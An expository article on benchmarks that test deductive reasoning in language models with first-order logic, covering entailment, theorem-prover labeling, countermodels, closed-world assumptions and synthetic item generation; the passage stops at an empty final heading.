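# Testing Deductive Reasoning in Language Models with First-Order Logic and Proof Checking

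## The task and the logic behind it

Deductive reasoning is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Since 2020, researchers have been testing it in language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) by giving the model a few English sentences to accept as true, the premises, and another sentence, the hypothesis. The model then decides whether the premises prove the hypothesis, disprove it, or do neither. Each English sentence has a counterpart in first-order logic, a formal language precise enough for a program to compute the right answer, so grading relies on the formulas rather than a reader's judgment of what follows from the premises.

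### One item in English and in logic

*FOLIO* (Han, Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of short stories with a formula beside every sentence. One story, based on the Wikipedia page about wild turkeys, has six premises. The wording and predicate names below are slightly shortened.

| | Premise | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are six types of wild turkeys: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated. | ∀x (WildTurkey(x) → (Eastern(x) ∨ Osceola(x) ∨ Gould(x) ∨ Merriam(x) ∨ RioGrande(x) ∨ Ocellated(x))) |
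| 2 | Tom is not an Eastern wild turkey. | ¬Eastern(tom) |
| 3 | Tom is not an Osceola wild turkey. | ¬Osceola(tom) |
| 4 | Tom is not a Gould's wild turkey. | ¬Gould(tom) |
| 5 | Tom is neither a Merriam's nor a Rio Grande wild turkey. | ¬Merriam(tom) ∧ ¬RioGrande(tom) |
| 6 | Tom is a wild turkey. | WildTurkey(tom) |

Three hypotheses go with the story, each with its label.

| | Hypothesis | Formula | Label |
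|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey. | Ocellated(tom) | True |
| B | Tom is an Eastern wild turkey. | Eastern(tom) | False |
| C | Joey is a wild turkey. | WildTurkey(joey) | Unknown |

In the formulas, *tom* and *joey* are names of individuals. WildTurkey and Eastern are predicates, which stand for properties, so WildTurkey(tom) means that Tom is a wild turkey. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("one or the other or both") and → ("if … then") build larger formulas out of smaller ones. A formula with → is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false, so a conditional that begins "if x is a wild turkey" is true of anything that isn't one, such as a goldfish. The quantifier ∀x means "for every thing x". Premise 1 then reads "for every thing x, if x is a wild turkey, x is Eastern or Osceola or one of the other four".

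The other quantifier, ∃x, means "there is at least one thing x". The turkey story does not use it, but *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) does. Apart from the choice of letters, it translates "A human chased a donkey that chased it" as ∃x ∃y (Human(x) ∧ Donkey(y) ∧ Chased(x, y) ∧ Chased(y, x)). Chased has two places because it expresses a relation between two things, while the turkey predicates have one place each.

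A formula can leave out part of the meaning of the English sentence it translates. The formula for Premise 1 allows a turkey to be two types at once, because ∨ means "one or the other or both". Suppose all we knew about Tom was that he is an Ocellated wild turkey. Most readers would conclude that he is not Eastern, but that does not follow from the formulas, so the correct label for hypothesis B would change from false to unknown.

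### Working out the labels by hand

Hypothesis A takes all six premises. Premise 1 holds for everything, so it holds for Tom: if Tom is a wild turkey, he is of one of the six types. Premise 6 supplies the "if" part, which gives

Eastern(tom) ∨ Osceola(tom) ∨ Gould(tom) ∨ Merriam(tom) ∨ RioGrande(tom) ∨ Ocellated(tom).

Premises 2, 3 and 4 rule out the first three options, and premise 5 rules out the next two. Only Ocellated(tom) remains, so the label is true.

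Hypothesis B needs no inference at all. Its negation, ¬Eastern(tom), is premise 2 word for word, and the label is false.

Hypothesis C needs a different kind of argument because no premise mentions Joey. In a world whose only inhabitants are Tom and Joey, both Ocellated wild turkeys, all six premises are true and so is C. If Joey is instead a goldfish, to which none of the predicates applies, C is false. The premises about Tom are unaffected, and premise 1 still holds because its "if" part is false of a goldfish. Since C can be either true or false when all the premises are true, its label is unknown.

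The same English sentence can be translated into different formulas. *LogiCoT* (2023), a paper on training models with examples of logical reasoning, reprints the turkey story with premise 2 as ¬(WildTurkey(tom) ∧ Eastern(tom)), which means that Tom is not both a wild turkey and Eastern. All three labels stay the same, but disproving B now requires an inference from this formula and WildTurkey(tom), whereas the version above needed only a lookup. So the number of reasoning steps in an item, which many benchmarks report as a measure of difficulty, depends partly on how the English was translated.

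### Entailment, validity and proof

The hand-worked answers relied on entailment. Premises *entail* a sentence when the sentence is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. A situation here is a set of things, plus a specification of which thing each name refers to and which things each predicate applies to. An argument is *valid* when its premises entail its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the equivalent condition that no interpretation of the symbols makes all the premises true and the conclusion false.

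Under this definition, an argument can be valid even if its premises are false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. Both premises are false, but if they were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well, so the argument is valid. A test item built on it would be labeled "true", and a model that answered "false" because toasters are not time-travel devices in reality would be wrong.

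The opposite error, accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true, is easier to miss. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives there too, and so he must be a pope. Every sentence of this was true while he was alive, but the argument is invalid. It has the form "all F are G; a is G; therefore a is F", which Rabern and colleagues use to illustrate a *countermodel*, a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. Suppose a world contains only two things, 0 and 1, where F applies only to 0, G applies to both, and a names 1. Every F is then G, and a is G, but a is not F. One countermodel is enough to show that the premises don't entail the conclusion. A benchmark would therefore label the hypothesis that John Paul II is a pope "unknown", and a model that relied on its knowledge of papal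 history would answer incorrectly.

Showing that premises do entail a sentence seems harder, because there are infinitely many situations to check. A *proof* avoids checking them individually by using a finite series of steps from the premises to the conclusion, each following a fixed rule. The best-known rule is modus ponens, which concludes G from F and F → G. In Tom's case, it gave "Tom is of one of the six types" from "Tom is a wild turkey" and "if Tom is a wild turkey, he is of one of the six types". Such rules depend only on the form of the formulas. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, illustrate this with a false conditional: the Earth revolves around the sun, and if it does, it has no seasons, so it has no seasons. The step is still a valid use of modus ponens. They also give an invalid rule, which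 concludes G from F and F ∨ G. It fails because when F is true, F ∨ G is true whether or not G is. The proof about Tom used a similar but valid rule, which concludes G from ¬F and F ∨ G.

Two theorems connect proofs with situations. A system of rules is *sound* if every sentence that the rules derive from some premises is a sentence that those premises entail. No correct proof then leads from truth to falsehood. A system is *complete* if the converse holds as well, so that whenever premises entail a sentence, some proof of it exists. Kurt Gödel showed in 1930 that first-order logic has complete systems of rules. In practical terms, soundness is the reason to trust a proof that passes a check, and completeness is the guarantee that no entailment lies beyond the reach of proof. Completeness does not say how long the search for a proof will take. (Philosophers also call an *argument* sound when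 it is valid and its premises are true. None of these benchmarks asks for that, since the model has to take the premises as given.)

The labels can now have exact definitions. Write P for the premises, h for the hypothesis and ⊨ for "entails".

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| True | P ⊨ h |
| False | P ⊨ ¬h |
| Unknown | neither P ⊨ h nor P ⊨ ¬h |

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions in terms of what one can derive: the hypothesis, its negation, or neither. Because of soundness and completeness, the two phrasings agree. The label "False" requires a disproof, so the absence of a proof is not enough. "Unknown" is also a definite claim about the premises, established by a countermodel to h and another to ¬h. A language model that answers "Unknown" only because it cannot find the proof is therefore wrong. The scheme presupposes consistent premises.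 Contradictory premises are never all true together, so they entail every sentence and its negation, and an item built on them would be both true and false.

The scheme is still in use. *QMFOL* (2026) applies it to 2,880 generated problems, 960 for each label. The problems use a restricted logic in which every predicate takes one argument, as in the turkey story.

### Three tests from one item

An item like the turkey story can support three quite different tests, depending on what the model has to hand in.

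In the *label test*, the model reads the English and answers true, false or unknown. The score is answer accuracy, the share of items labeled correctly. This test isolates individual skills less than the other two because it covers everything from reading the sentences to judging what follows, and it lets the model choose its method. A blind guess is right one time in three if the labels are equally common, and a model might get hypothesis B right only because premise 2 contains the same words with a "not" added. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) object to scoring answers alone because a model that reaches the right answer through a spurious inference gets full credit.

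In the *translation test*, the model turns the English into formulas, and a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, uses them to decide the label. Han and colleagues proposed this as a second task for FOLIO and scored it by execution accuracy, the share of labels that are correct. The prover does the deduction, so the test isolates formalization, the skill of finding the logical structure of a sentence. The isolation is imperfect because a wrong translation can still produce correct labels. Suppose a model reverses the arrow in premise 1 and writes that everything of one of the six types is a wild turkey. The prover can no longer show that Tom is Ocellated, so it labels hypothesis A unknown, but hypotheses B and C still get their correct labels.

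In the *proof test*, the model writes out the argument and a program checks it. An item counts toward proof accuracy only if both the label and the proof are correct. This isolates the ability to choose premises and chain valid steps, which is closest to what people ordinarily mean by deduction. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) gives a typical example. Charlie is blue, and anyone blue is kind, so Charlie is kind. Kind people are young, so Charlie is young. Charlie is also big, and anyone big and young is quiet, so Charlie is quiet. A checker can compare each of the three steps with the rule it cites. For stricter checking, the argument can be written in a language such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies proofs. *LeanReasoner* (2024) translates the turkey story into Lean, with "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" and its negation as two separate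 theorems to attempt. Items labeled "unknown" fit this test badly because there is no proof to write. *ProofWriter* has the model output "None" for them, but a full justification would need countermodels.

There is good evidence that these are separate skills. Rabern and colleagues tested models on translation, constructing countermodels, and a version of the label test in which the model picks which of six candidate conclusions follow. GPT-4o scored 86.3% on picking conclusions and 10.0% on countermodels. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one trained to write long intermediate reasoning before it answers), scored above 95% on all three tasks, so not all language models have this gap. A training experiment also suggests that the skills are separate. Training a small Llama model on 100,000 translation examples raised its translation score from 8.3% to 95.0%, but its score on picking conclusions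 rose only from 36.7% to 39.7%, a difference that could be due to chance with 300 questions.

### Separating logic from world knowledge

The three-way question is older than the benchmarks that pair it with formulas. Arkoudas and Batzoglou trace it to Recognizing Textual Entailment, a series of competitions that began in 2005 and adopted a three-way version in 2008. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) later supplied a large set of sentence pairs labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. People chose the labels and sometimes disagreed. One pair, about a happy woman in a fairy costume, received three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction.

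Such pairs test a mixture of abilities. In one of them, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The corpus labels "there are at least three people on a loading dock" as entailed and the statement that she takes no money for her sticks as a contradiction. Both labels are sensible, but neither follows from logical form alone. The first requires knowing that men and women are people and that no woman is a man, and the second requires knowing something about what selling is. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that "Tom is tall and thin" entails "Tom is tall" whatever the adjectives mean, while the step from "Tom is thin" to "Tom is not overweight" depends on the meanings of the words. They add that when annotators decide what counts as entailment, a model can score well by reproducing common mistakes in reasoning.

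A model can also score well on such a dataset without doing any inference. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a simple text classifier did well when it saw only the hypotheses, not the premises. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label in their wording. For neutral hypotheses, for example, they often added a clause about someone's purpose.

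Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) took a different approach in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, with a dataset called RuleTaker. A program generates facts and rules in logic, then expresses them in template English such as "Big people are rough", so the text contains everything needed for the answer. The only labels are "true" and "false", because RuleTaker makes a *closed-world assumption*, under which anything that cannot be proved counts as false. In one example, Bob is big and round, and the rules imply that anyone who is young and round is kind. Nothing shows that Bob is young, so "Bob is kind" is false, although no premise contradicts it. Joey's label would also be false under this assumption. For their ProofWriter dataset, Tafjord and colleagues added a version without the assumption, which restored the label "unknown", and asked for proofs as well as answers.

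Han and colleagues thought these synthetic items were too narrow. RuleTaker has a vocabulary of 101 words, while FOLIO has 4,351. People wrote and annotated FOLIO's stories by hand, using a wider range of logical forms. But Han and colleagues also wanted the stories to be realistic, so prior knowledge can help again. Someone who knows a lot about turkeys has an advantage on a story about turkeys, at least when the hypothesis agrees with the facts.

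For FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), Morishita and colleagues use a program that draws the content of each sentence at random. A premise may concern a hamburger that runs, so a model can't rely on what it has read about hamburgers. The program builds each proof from a small set of basic rules, from which all other valid rules follow by Gödel's completeness theorem. The model has to produce the proof along with a verdict of proved, disproved or unknown. In 2026, Arkoudas and Batzoglou used problems written in symbols instead of English, which removes both world knowledge and translation from the test.

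## How the correct label is computed

The labels true, false and unknown are defined by entailment, and a theorem prover tests entailment by searching for a contradiction.

### Two runs of a prover

To test whether the premises entail a hypothesis, a prover adds the negation of the hypothesis to the premises and derives consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, the premises and the negated hypothesis can't all be true, so the hypothesis follows. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called *proof by refutation*, as the main working principle of provers such as Vampire. The first run can establish only that the hypothesis is true. A second run adds the hypothesis instead of its negation to test whether the premises disprove it.

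Three premises from a FOLIO story about office workers will serve as an example. The variable x ranges over employees.

| | Premise | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employees who are efficient in daily work perform better than others. | ∀x (Efficient(x) → Better(x)) |
| 2 | Employees who perform better than others have more chances of promotion. | ∀x (Better(x) → Promotable(x)) |
| 3 | James does not have more chances of promotion. | ¬Promotable(james) |

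Suppose the hypothesis is that James is efficient, written Efficient(james). The prover first rewrites the conditionals with "or", so that premise 1 becomes ¬Efficient(x) ∨ Better(x). It then applies resolution, which cancels a statement in one formula against its negation in another and joins whatever is left of the two formulas. If one formula has the variable x where the other has a name, the prover replaces x with the name.

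The first run adds ¬Efficient(james) to the premises. Premises 2 and 3 give ¬Better(james), which together with premise 1 gives ¬Efficient(james), a formula already in the set. Premises 1 and 2 give ¬Efficient(x) ∨ Promotable(x), which leads to nothing new either. The prover can derive no more new formulas and has found no contradiction, so the premises do not entail that James is efficient.

The second run adds Efficient(james) instead:

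| | Formula | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Efficient(james) | the hypothesis |
| 5 | Better(james) | 1 and 4 |
| 6 | Promotable(james) | 2 and 5 |
| 7 | contradiction | 3 and 6 |

The premises entail that James is not efficient, and the label is false. In general, the pair of outcomes fixes the label as follows.

| Premises with ¬h | Premises with h | Result |
|---|---|---|
| contradictory | consistent | True |
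| consistent | contradictory | False |
| consistent | consistent | Unknown |
| contradictory | contradictory | the premises contradict each other |

The condition in the table is consistency, which is stronger than the prover finding no contradiction. In the first run about James, the two were equivalent because the search was finite.

### Why "unknown" is the hard label

Many searches never end, because when premises contain relations and existence claims, each step can produce material for another, and the prover may keep deriving new formulas forever. First-order logic is *semi-decidable*, which means that a program can eventually confirm every entailment but can't always detect that there is none. It can confirm entailments by going through all possible proofs in order of length, since completeness guarantees that every entailment has a proof. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed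 independently in 1936 that no program can correctly report, in every case, that no proof exists. If a prover has run for an hour without finding a contradiction, we therefore can't conclude that there is no proof, because it might still find one.

A timeout is therefore a missing result, and recording it as "unknown" is a guess. Justifying "unknown" requires two countermodels, one to the hypothesis and one to its negation. For example, one of FOLIO's hypotheses for the office story is that James exercises every week. Suppose the world contains only James, and he is not efficient, better than others, or promotable. The three premises above hold whether or not he exercises every week, so the case where he doesn't is a countermodel to the hypothesis, and the case where he does is a countermodel to its negation.

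Programs called finite model finders look for such worlds. The best known in this field is Mace4, the companion of the theorem prover Prover9. It searches for a finite world that satisfies a list of formulas, trying one size of world at a time (McCune, *Mace4 Reference Manual and Guide*). If the list consists of the premises and a negated hypothesis, any world it finds is a countermodel. The Prover9 manual (2009) recommends running Mace4 before the prover or alongside it, and the two programs accept mostly the same input files. A careful labeling program would thus make four searches, one for a contradiction and one for a model in each of the two enlarged sets.

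Even four searches can fail to establish the correct label. Suppose the premises are that for everything there is something taller, and that if a is taller than b and b is taller than c, then a is taller than c. The hypothesis is that something is taller than itself. In a finite world, repeatedly moving from one thing to a taller one eventually leads back to a thing already visited, and by the second premise that thing is taller than itself. So the hypothesis holds in every finite world where the premises do. It fails among the whole numbers, with "taller" read as "greater", so the premises don't entail it. The correct label is "unknown", but Mace4 could search ever larger finite worlds without finding the countermodel needed to prove it.

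This cannot happen in some restricted parts of first-order logic. In *monadic* logic, where every predicate takes one argument, things with the same properties are interchangeable. The turkey story has seven predicates, and each either applies to a given thing or doesn't, so there are at most 2⁷ = 128 kinds of thing. With k predicates the limit is 2ᵏ. If the language has no sign for "is identical to", merging all things of one kind into one doesn't change whether any formula is true. So if a hypothesis has a countermodel, it has one with at most 128 things, and a program can in principle check every world up to that size. Leopold Löwenheim proved in 1915 that this logic is decidable, meaning that a program can always reach the right yes-or-no answer.

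*QMFOL* uses monadic logic, with the stated aim of controlling the structure of the problems. Its generator constructs "unknown" items so that their label is determined before any prover runs. In one type, the premises imply that anything with certain properties is A or B, another premise assigns those properties to something, and the hypothesis is that this thing is A. The premises don't determine which of the two it is, so the label is "unknown". A language model translates the formulas into English and then back into formulas, and the item is kept only if the prover Vampire computes the intended label from the result.

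Another way to guarantee an answer is to limit which worlds are checked. *TANSAR* (2026), a paper on editable memories, tests FOLIO's formulas only on worlds made up of the individuals named in the story plus one anonymous individual. Any countermodel this method finds is genuine, but it may miss a larger one, so with this method "true" and "false" are the less certain verdicts. The method's verdict matched FOLIO's label on 187 of the 199 validation items whose premises it could parse. The twelve mismatches may not all be the method's errors, since some of FOLIO's labels are wrong.

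Evaluations do not always distinguish failed searches from real unknowns. *Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (Ni, Xiao and Liang, 2026) correctly records timeouts as a separate type of failure, but its labeling rule assigns "unknown" whenever neither run shows a contradiction. The solver Z3, which one of the paper's systems uses, can also stop without a verdict, and the rule as stated doesn't exclude that case.

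### Premises that contradict each other

Contradictory premises entail every sentence, so the prover finds a contradiction in both runs. A program that completes both runs will detect this, but one that stops at the first success will report whichever label it tests first. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) documented this effect in a system where a language model writes the formulas and Prover9 tests the hypothesis before its negation. Canoğlu and Qara used the prover to recheck cases in which the model had answered "unknown". This changed 378 answers, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52, the formulas contradicted each other and the answer became "true". Another 28 answers based on contradictory formulas were right only because the correct label happened to be "true".

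One of the 41 concerns a woman named Michelle. One premise is that everyone who "either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults" can express themselves. In the benchmark, this means exactly one of the two, but the model's formula also allowed both. Other premises imply that Michelle thinks outside the box but can't express herself, which contradicts the model's formula. Prover9 used this contradiction to prove the hypothesis that Michelle is creative. Under the intended reading, the premises are consistent and entail that she is not creative.

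The obvious safeguard is to check first whether the premises are consistent on their own. Ni and colleagues did this when they rechecked FOLIO, and sent inconsistent sets of formulas to a repair procedure, with manual review for those it could not fix. A model finder can settle the question quickly, since one world in which all the premises are true shows that they are consistent. However, the safeguard can lower a system's score. Canoğlu and Qara calculate that refusing to change an answer on the basis of contradictory formulas would make their corrections on the ProverQA benchmark more reliable but reduce accuracy by 1.5 points, because the system would lose 27 answers that were right by luck.

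LogicNLI, a benchmark of generated facts and rules, keeps contradictions and labels them "paradox" (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*). A statement is a paradox when the premises prove both it and its negation. In the paper's example, Anna is static, static people are clever, if anyone is clever then Bob is not good, and anyone who is not good is round. These premises prove that Bob is round. If they also include the fact that Bob is not round, the statement "Bob is round" is a paradox.

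In first-order logic, that added fact would make every statement a paradox, including statements about Anna that have nothing to do with Bob's shape. LogicNLI instead applies the label to individual statements. It considers only reasoning from cause to effect, so a contradiction about Bob need not spread to Anna. The fourth label therefore relies on a weaker notion of proof than a standard prover does, and running Vampire on the same premises could give different labels.

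Tian and colleagues introduced the paradox label to make guessing harder, since a model has to look for an argument on each side. They trained the language model RoBERTa separately on LogicNLI and on a version without paradoxes, then took six-step items that it had answered correctly and asked it to judge every intermediate conclusion. It judged all of them correctly in 53.1% of the items after training with paradoxes and in 0.9% after training without. The label may not explain the whole difference, because the version with paradoxes also had more training items (16,000 against 12,000) and more sentences in each (24 against 15).

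### Closed and open worlds

Everything so far assumes an *open world*, in which the premises may leave questions unsettled. Under the closed-world assumption of RuleTaker, what the premises can't prove is false. ProofWriter exists in both versions, and Tafjord and colleagues print an example that shows the difference. Its facts are that Anne is white, Charlie is young, Dave is round and Erin is quiet. According to the rules:

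- smart people are rough;
- white people are smart, and so are young people;
- people who are rough and white are smart;
- people who are rough and young are blue.

The hypothesis is "Dave is rough". To be rough, Dave would have to be smart, and to be smart, he would have to be white or young, but the only fact given about him is that he is round.

| Hypothesis | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
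| Dave is rough. | Unknown | False |
| Dave is not rough. | Unknown | True |

If we add the premise that Dave is young, "Dave is rough" becomes true in both versions, and the closed-world conclusion that he is not rough no longer holds. Under entailment, an extra premise can add conclusions but can't remove any. So the two-run procedure doesn't produce closed-world labels by itself. A program has to derive everything the rules allow and then count the rest as false.

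The closed-world assumption also affects what the rules can derive. Another ProofWriter example includes the premises that Erin is young and that anyone young and not kind is big. These two premises alone prove neither that Erin is kind nor that she is not. A closed-world program treats her as not kind because it can't prove that she is kind, so it applies the rule and labels "Erin is big" true. In an open world, the rule doesn't apply and the label is unknown. Treating a statement as false because it can't be proved is called *negation as failure*. *Probabilistic Graph Reasoning for Natural Proof Generation* (2021), which also uses closed-world data, gives the example of a circuit that counts as having no switch because it can't be proved to have one.

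Rules that use negation as failure can be circular. If Bob is red unless he is blue, and blue unless he is red, then he could be either, so the closed-world label of "Bob is red" has no single correct value. Tafjord and colleagues found that a bug had let a few rule sets with this kind of defect into RuleTaker, and they generated new data without such rule sets.

ProofWriter's open-world labels come from applying rules forward, from conditions to conclusions, which misses some things that first-order logic entails. One printed example has the premises that the lion is not big and that anything that chases the lion is big. It follows that the lion does not chase itself, since otherwise it would be big. But this conclusion is missing from the nine sentences listed as all the implications of the premises. A question about whether the lion chases itself would thus get the label "unknown", while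 the two-run procedure gives "false".

The problem seems to affect only a few labels. *TANSAR* reproduced all the labels of 600 open-world questions using only forward rule application. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) also tests its system on 600 open-world questions, and it lists six items labeled "unknown" that are provably true or false. A model that reasons correctly in first-order logic loses points on such items.

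### Does "all A are B" imply that there is an A?

In first-order logic, "all A are B" does not imply that some A exists. The formula ∀x (A(x) → B(x)) is true if nothing is A, because A(x) → B(x) is true of anything that is not A. If the premises of an item say that there are no dragons, then "all dragons are green" and "no dragons are green" are both labeled true. Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, takes "all A are B" to imply that some A exists, an assumption known as *existential import*.

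A label can depend on whether "all" statements are taken to imply that their subjects exist. Suppose all unicorns are animals and all unicorns have horns. The traditional reading assumes that unicorns exist, so it follows that some animal has a horn. In first-order logic the label is unknown, because both premises hold in a world without unicorns, even if no animal there has a horn.

FOLIO's more complex stories grew out of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about how categories overlap. Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues say that 24 of the 256 types of syllogism are valid and that they built their templates from combinations of those 24. That traditional count relies on existential import, the assumption that the categories have members. Without it only 15 types are valid, and the unicorn argument is one of the nine that are not. A story built on one of those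 nine needs an extra premise stating that the category has a member. Naming a member is enough, as the turkey story does with Tom.

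## Generating test items from logical formulas

A benchmark that starts from English sentences needs a correct translation into logic before a prover can compute any label. Most large benchmarks avoid this problem by starting from formulas. A program builds the formulas, works out what follows from them, and then produces the English.

### Random facts and rules

The program behind RuleTaker starts with 1 to 16 random facts and 1 to 9 random rules. In the simpler of its two vocabularies, four people have attributes such as "blue" and "rough". The richer one has animals instead of people and adds relations such as chasing and eating. Each rule has one or more conditions, a conclusion, and at most one variable. The program applies the rules repeatedly until nothing new follows and records how it proved each sentence. It throws out inconsistent and circular rule sets and checks that at least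 one proof reaches the required depth.

In one example from Clark and colleagues, Bob is big, big people are rough, and rough people are green. "Bob is green" takes two rule applications, so its depth is 2. "Bob is big" is a stated fact and has depth 0. At each depth up to the maximum, the program picks one proved sentence as a question with the answer "true" and negates another to get a "false" one. It then adds the same number of questions about sentences that the rules can't prove. These sentences count as false under the closed-world assumption, so the program negates half of them to get more questions with the answer "true". A set of facts and rules with maximum depth d yields up to 4(d + 1) questions, or 24 for the deepest dataset, where d is 5.

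If a sentence has several proofs, its depth is that of the shallowest proof. For a sentence with no proof, Clark and colleagues use the depth at which the shallowest attempt to prove it fails. Accuracy "at depth 3" therefore averages over sentences whose depth is defined in two different ways.

Three templates turn the rules into English: "If … then …", "All … people are …" and "… people are …". Tafjord and colleagues kept this method for ProofWriter and supply all possible proofs with each question. The small vocabulary makes this feasible, although some questions in the deepest dataset still have more than 3,000 proofs.

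The method's weakness is that the solver finds whatever proofs exist among random sentences. Morishita and colleagues object that the designer cannot choose the proofs' inference rules, size or shape. They count only two inference rules in RuleTaker, both of which apply an if-then sentence to something that meets its condition. No RuleTaker proof requires assuming a statement and then refuting it.

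### Growing a proof first

In FLD, the program builds the proof before it has any premises. It uses a complete set of basic inference rules, such as "and"-introduction (from F and G, conclude F ∧ G) and "and"-elimination (from F ∧ G, conclude F). The proof is a tree with the conclusion at the root, the premises at the leaves and the intermediate conclusions in between.

Suppose the program first picks modus ponens. G becomes the root, with F and F → G as its leaves. The program then makes the tree deeper with a *forward* step, picking a rule that can use the current root as a premise. If it picks "and"-introduction, it adds a new leaf H and combines it with G, so the root becomes G ∧ H. The program fills out the tree's branches with *backward* steps, each time picking a leaf and a rule that could have produced it. If it picks H and "and"-elimination, H now follows from a new leaf, H ∧ K,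 instead of being a premise.

The program replaces each of the placeholders F, G, H and K with a formula made of up to three atomic statements, then gives each atomic statement a random phrase. Here F becomes ¬A, and G, H and K become the atomic statements B, C and D.

| | Place in the tree | Formula | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leaf F | ¬A | No earthquake occurs. |
| 2 | leaf F → G | ¬A → B | If no earthquake occurs, the hamburger runs. |
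| 3 | leaf H ∧ K | C ∧ D | Peter answers and the year ends. |
| | root G ∧ H | B ∧ C | The hamburger runs and Peter answers. |

The tree contains the proof. Sentences 1 and 2 imply "the hamburger runs", sentence 3 implies "Peter answers", and these two conclusions together imply the root.

The same tree can supply an item with any of the three labels:

- For "proved", the hypothesis is the root.
- For "disproved", it is the negation of the root: "It is not true that the hamburger runs and Peter answers."
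- For "unknown", the program deletes one or more leaves. Without sentence 3, nothing settles whether Peter answers.

Because its rules are complete, FLD can contain kinds of argument that RuleTaker can't. One printed item is a proof by contradiction about a "factotum" and a "balbriggan", words the program drew at random. The proof assumes that the factotum tinges, derives that the balbriggan is a Zinzendorf, derives from other premises that it is not one, and concludes that the factotum does not tinge.

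### Distractors that change the label

An item made only of leaves would be too easy in one respect, because every premise would be part of the proof. So the program adds distractors to an FLD item, up to about 20 of them. Some are formulas that resemble a real premise, such as (¬A ∧ B) → C when the premise is (A ∧ B) → C. Others are finished sentences with one word swapped for another. The rest are the leaves of a separate proof tree, from which a model can reason correctly for several steps and reach a conclusion unrelated to the hypothesis.

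By definition, a distractor doesn't affect the label, but a sentence that resembles a premise might. For example, "If an earthquake occurs, the hamburger runs" differs from sentence 2 of the item above by a single "no". Adding it is harmless as long as sentence 1 rules out an earthquake. But if the program deletes sentence 1 to make an "unknown" item, the label will be wrong, because the hamburger runs whether or not there is an earthquake, and the hypothesis still follows. A generator that combines deletions with distractors of this kind has to check the finished set of premises, because the tree alone no longer determines the label.

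The first release of FLD contained faulty items, though not necessarily for this reason. Morishita and colleagues found that some items had both a proof and a disproof of the same hypothesis. They fixed the problem in version 2, which is now the official release.

### Counting possible proofs

To explain why FLD is harder than RuleTaker, Morishita and colleagues estimate how many proof patterns each can produce. If the program chooses among A inference rules at each level of a proof tree of depth d, it can produce roughly Aᵈ patterns. They estimate that A is 2 for RuleTaker and about 10 for FLD.

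| Depth | A = 2 | A = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 8 | 256 | 100,000,000 |

The estimate is very rough, as they acknowledge. It counts one choice of rule per level, although a branching tree has several nodes on a level and each can come from a different rule. It also ignores that many rules don't fit a given node.

The estimated number of patterns measures variety rather than difficulty. Morishita and colleagues built two versions of FLD with depths up to 3 that differ only in their inference rules. The full set of rules allows an estimated 125 times as many patterns at depth 3, but proof accuracy was only modestly lower for a model trained on that version (66.8%, compared with 74.6% for the other). A solver doesn't have to consider every pattern, since the premises rule most of them out. The estimate is most useful for explaining why depths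 from different benchmarks aren't comparable. A depth-3 proof in RuleTaker applies if-then sentences three times in a row, whereas one in FLD may combine any of ten operations.

Basic rules also make proofs long. Contraposition, which turns "if F then G" into "if not G then not F", is a single step for most people, but deriving it from basic rules takes several. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced a successor, FLDx2, which adds common derived rules such as contraposition to the basic ones, for a total of about 50. They also enlarged the vocabulary from about 15,000 words to about 100,000. Proofs still take one to eight steps, but a single step can now replace several basic ones, so step counts in FLDx2 are not comparable with those in earlier datasets.

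### Near misses

FLDx2 is mainly a training set, and a large Llama model trained on it gained up to 30 points on other logic benchmarks. Its distractors address the mistake of drawing a conclusion when part of a required premise is missing. For example, H follows from F ∧ G and (F ∧ G) → H, but not from F and (F ∧ G) → H. In early experiments, models often concluded H in the second case anyway, because examples of valid steps hadn't taught them when a conclusion doesn't follow.

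The program therefore makes distractors by removing something that the proof needs. For the premise F ∧ G, it adds F alone. For the premise F → H, it adds (F ∧ G) → H, which has an extra condition. In English, if the real premise is "anyone who trains wins", the distractor might be "anyone who trains and sleeps well wins". A model that fails to account for the extra condition will use the distractor in an invalid step.

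These distractors have a logical advantage over the ones in FLD that add or remove a "not", because each follows from the premise it imitates. For example, if everyone who trains wins, then everyone who trains and sleeps well wins. Adding a sentence that the premises already entail can't change what they entail, so a near miss is always harmless when the original premise is present. If the original has been deleted, the near miss tests whether the model detects the missing premise. The program still has to check that the weaker sentence isn't enough on its own, since some proofs use only the F in F ∧ G.

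### One rule that fixes every label

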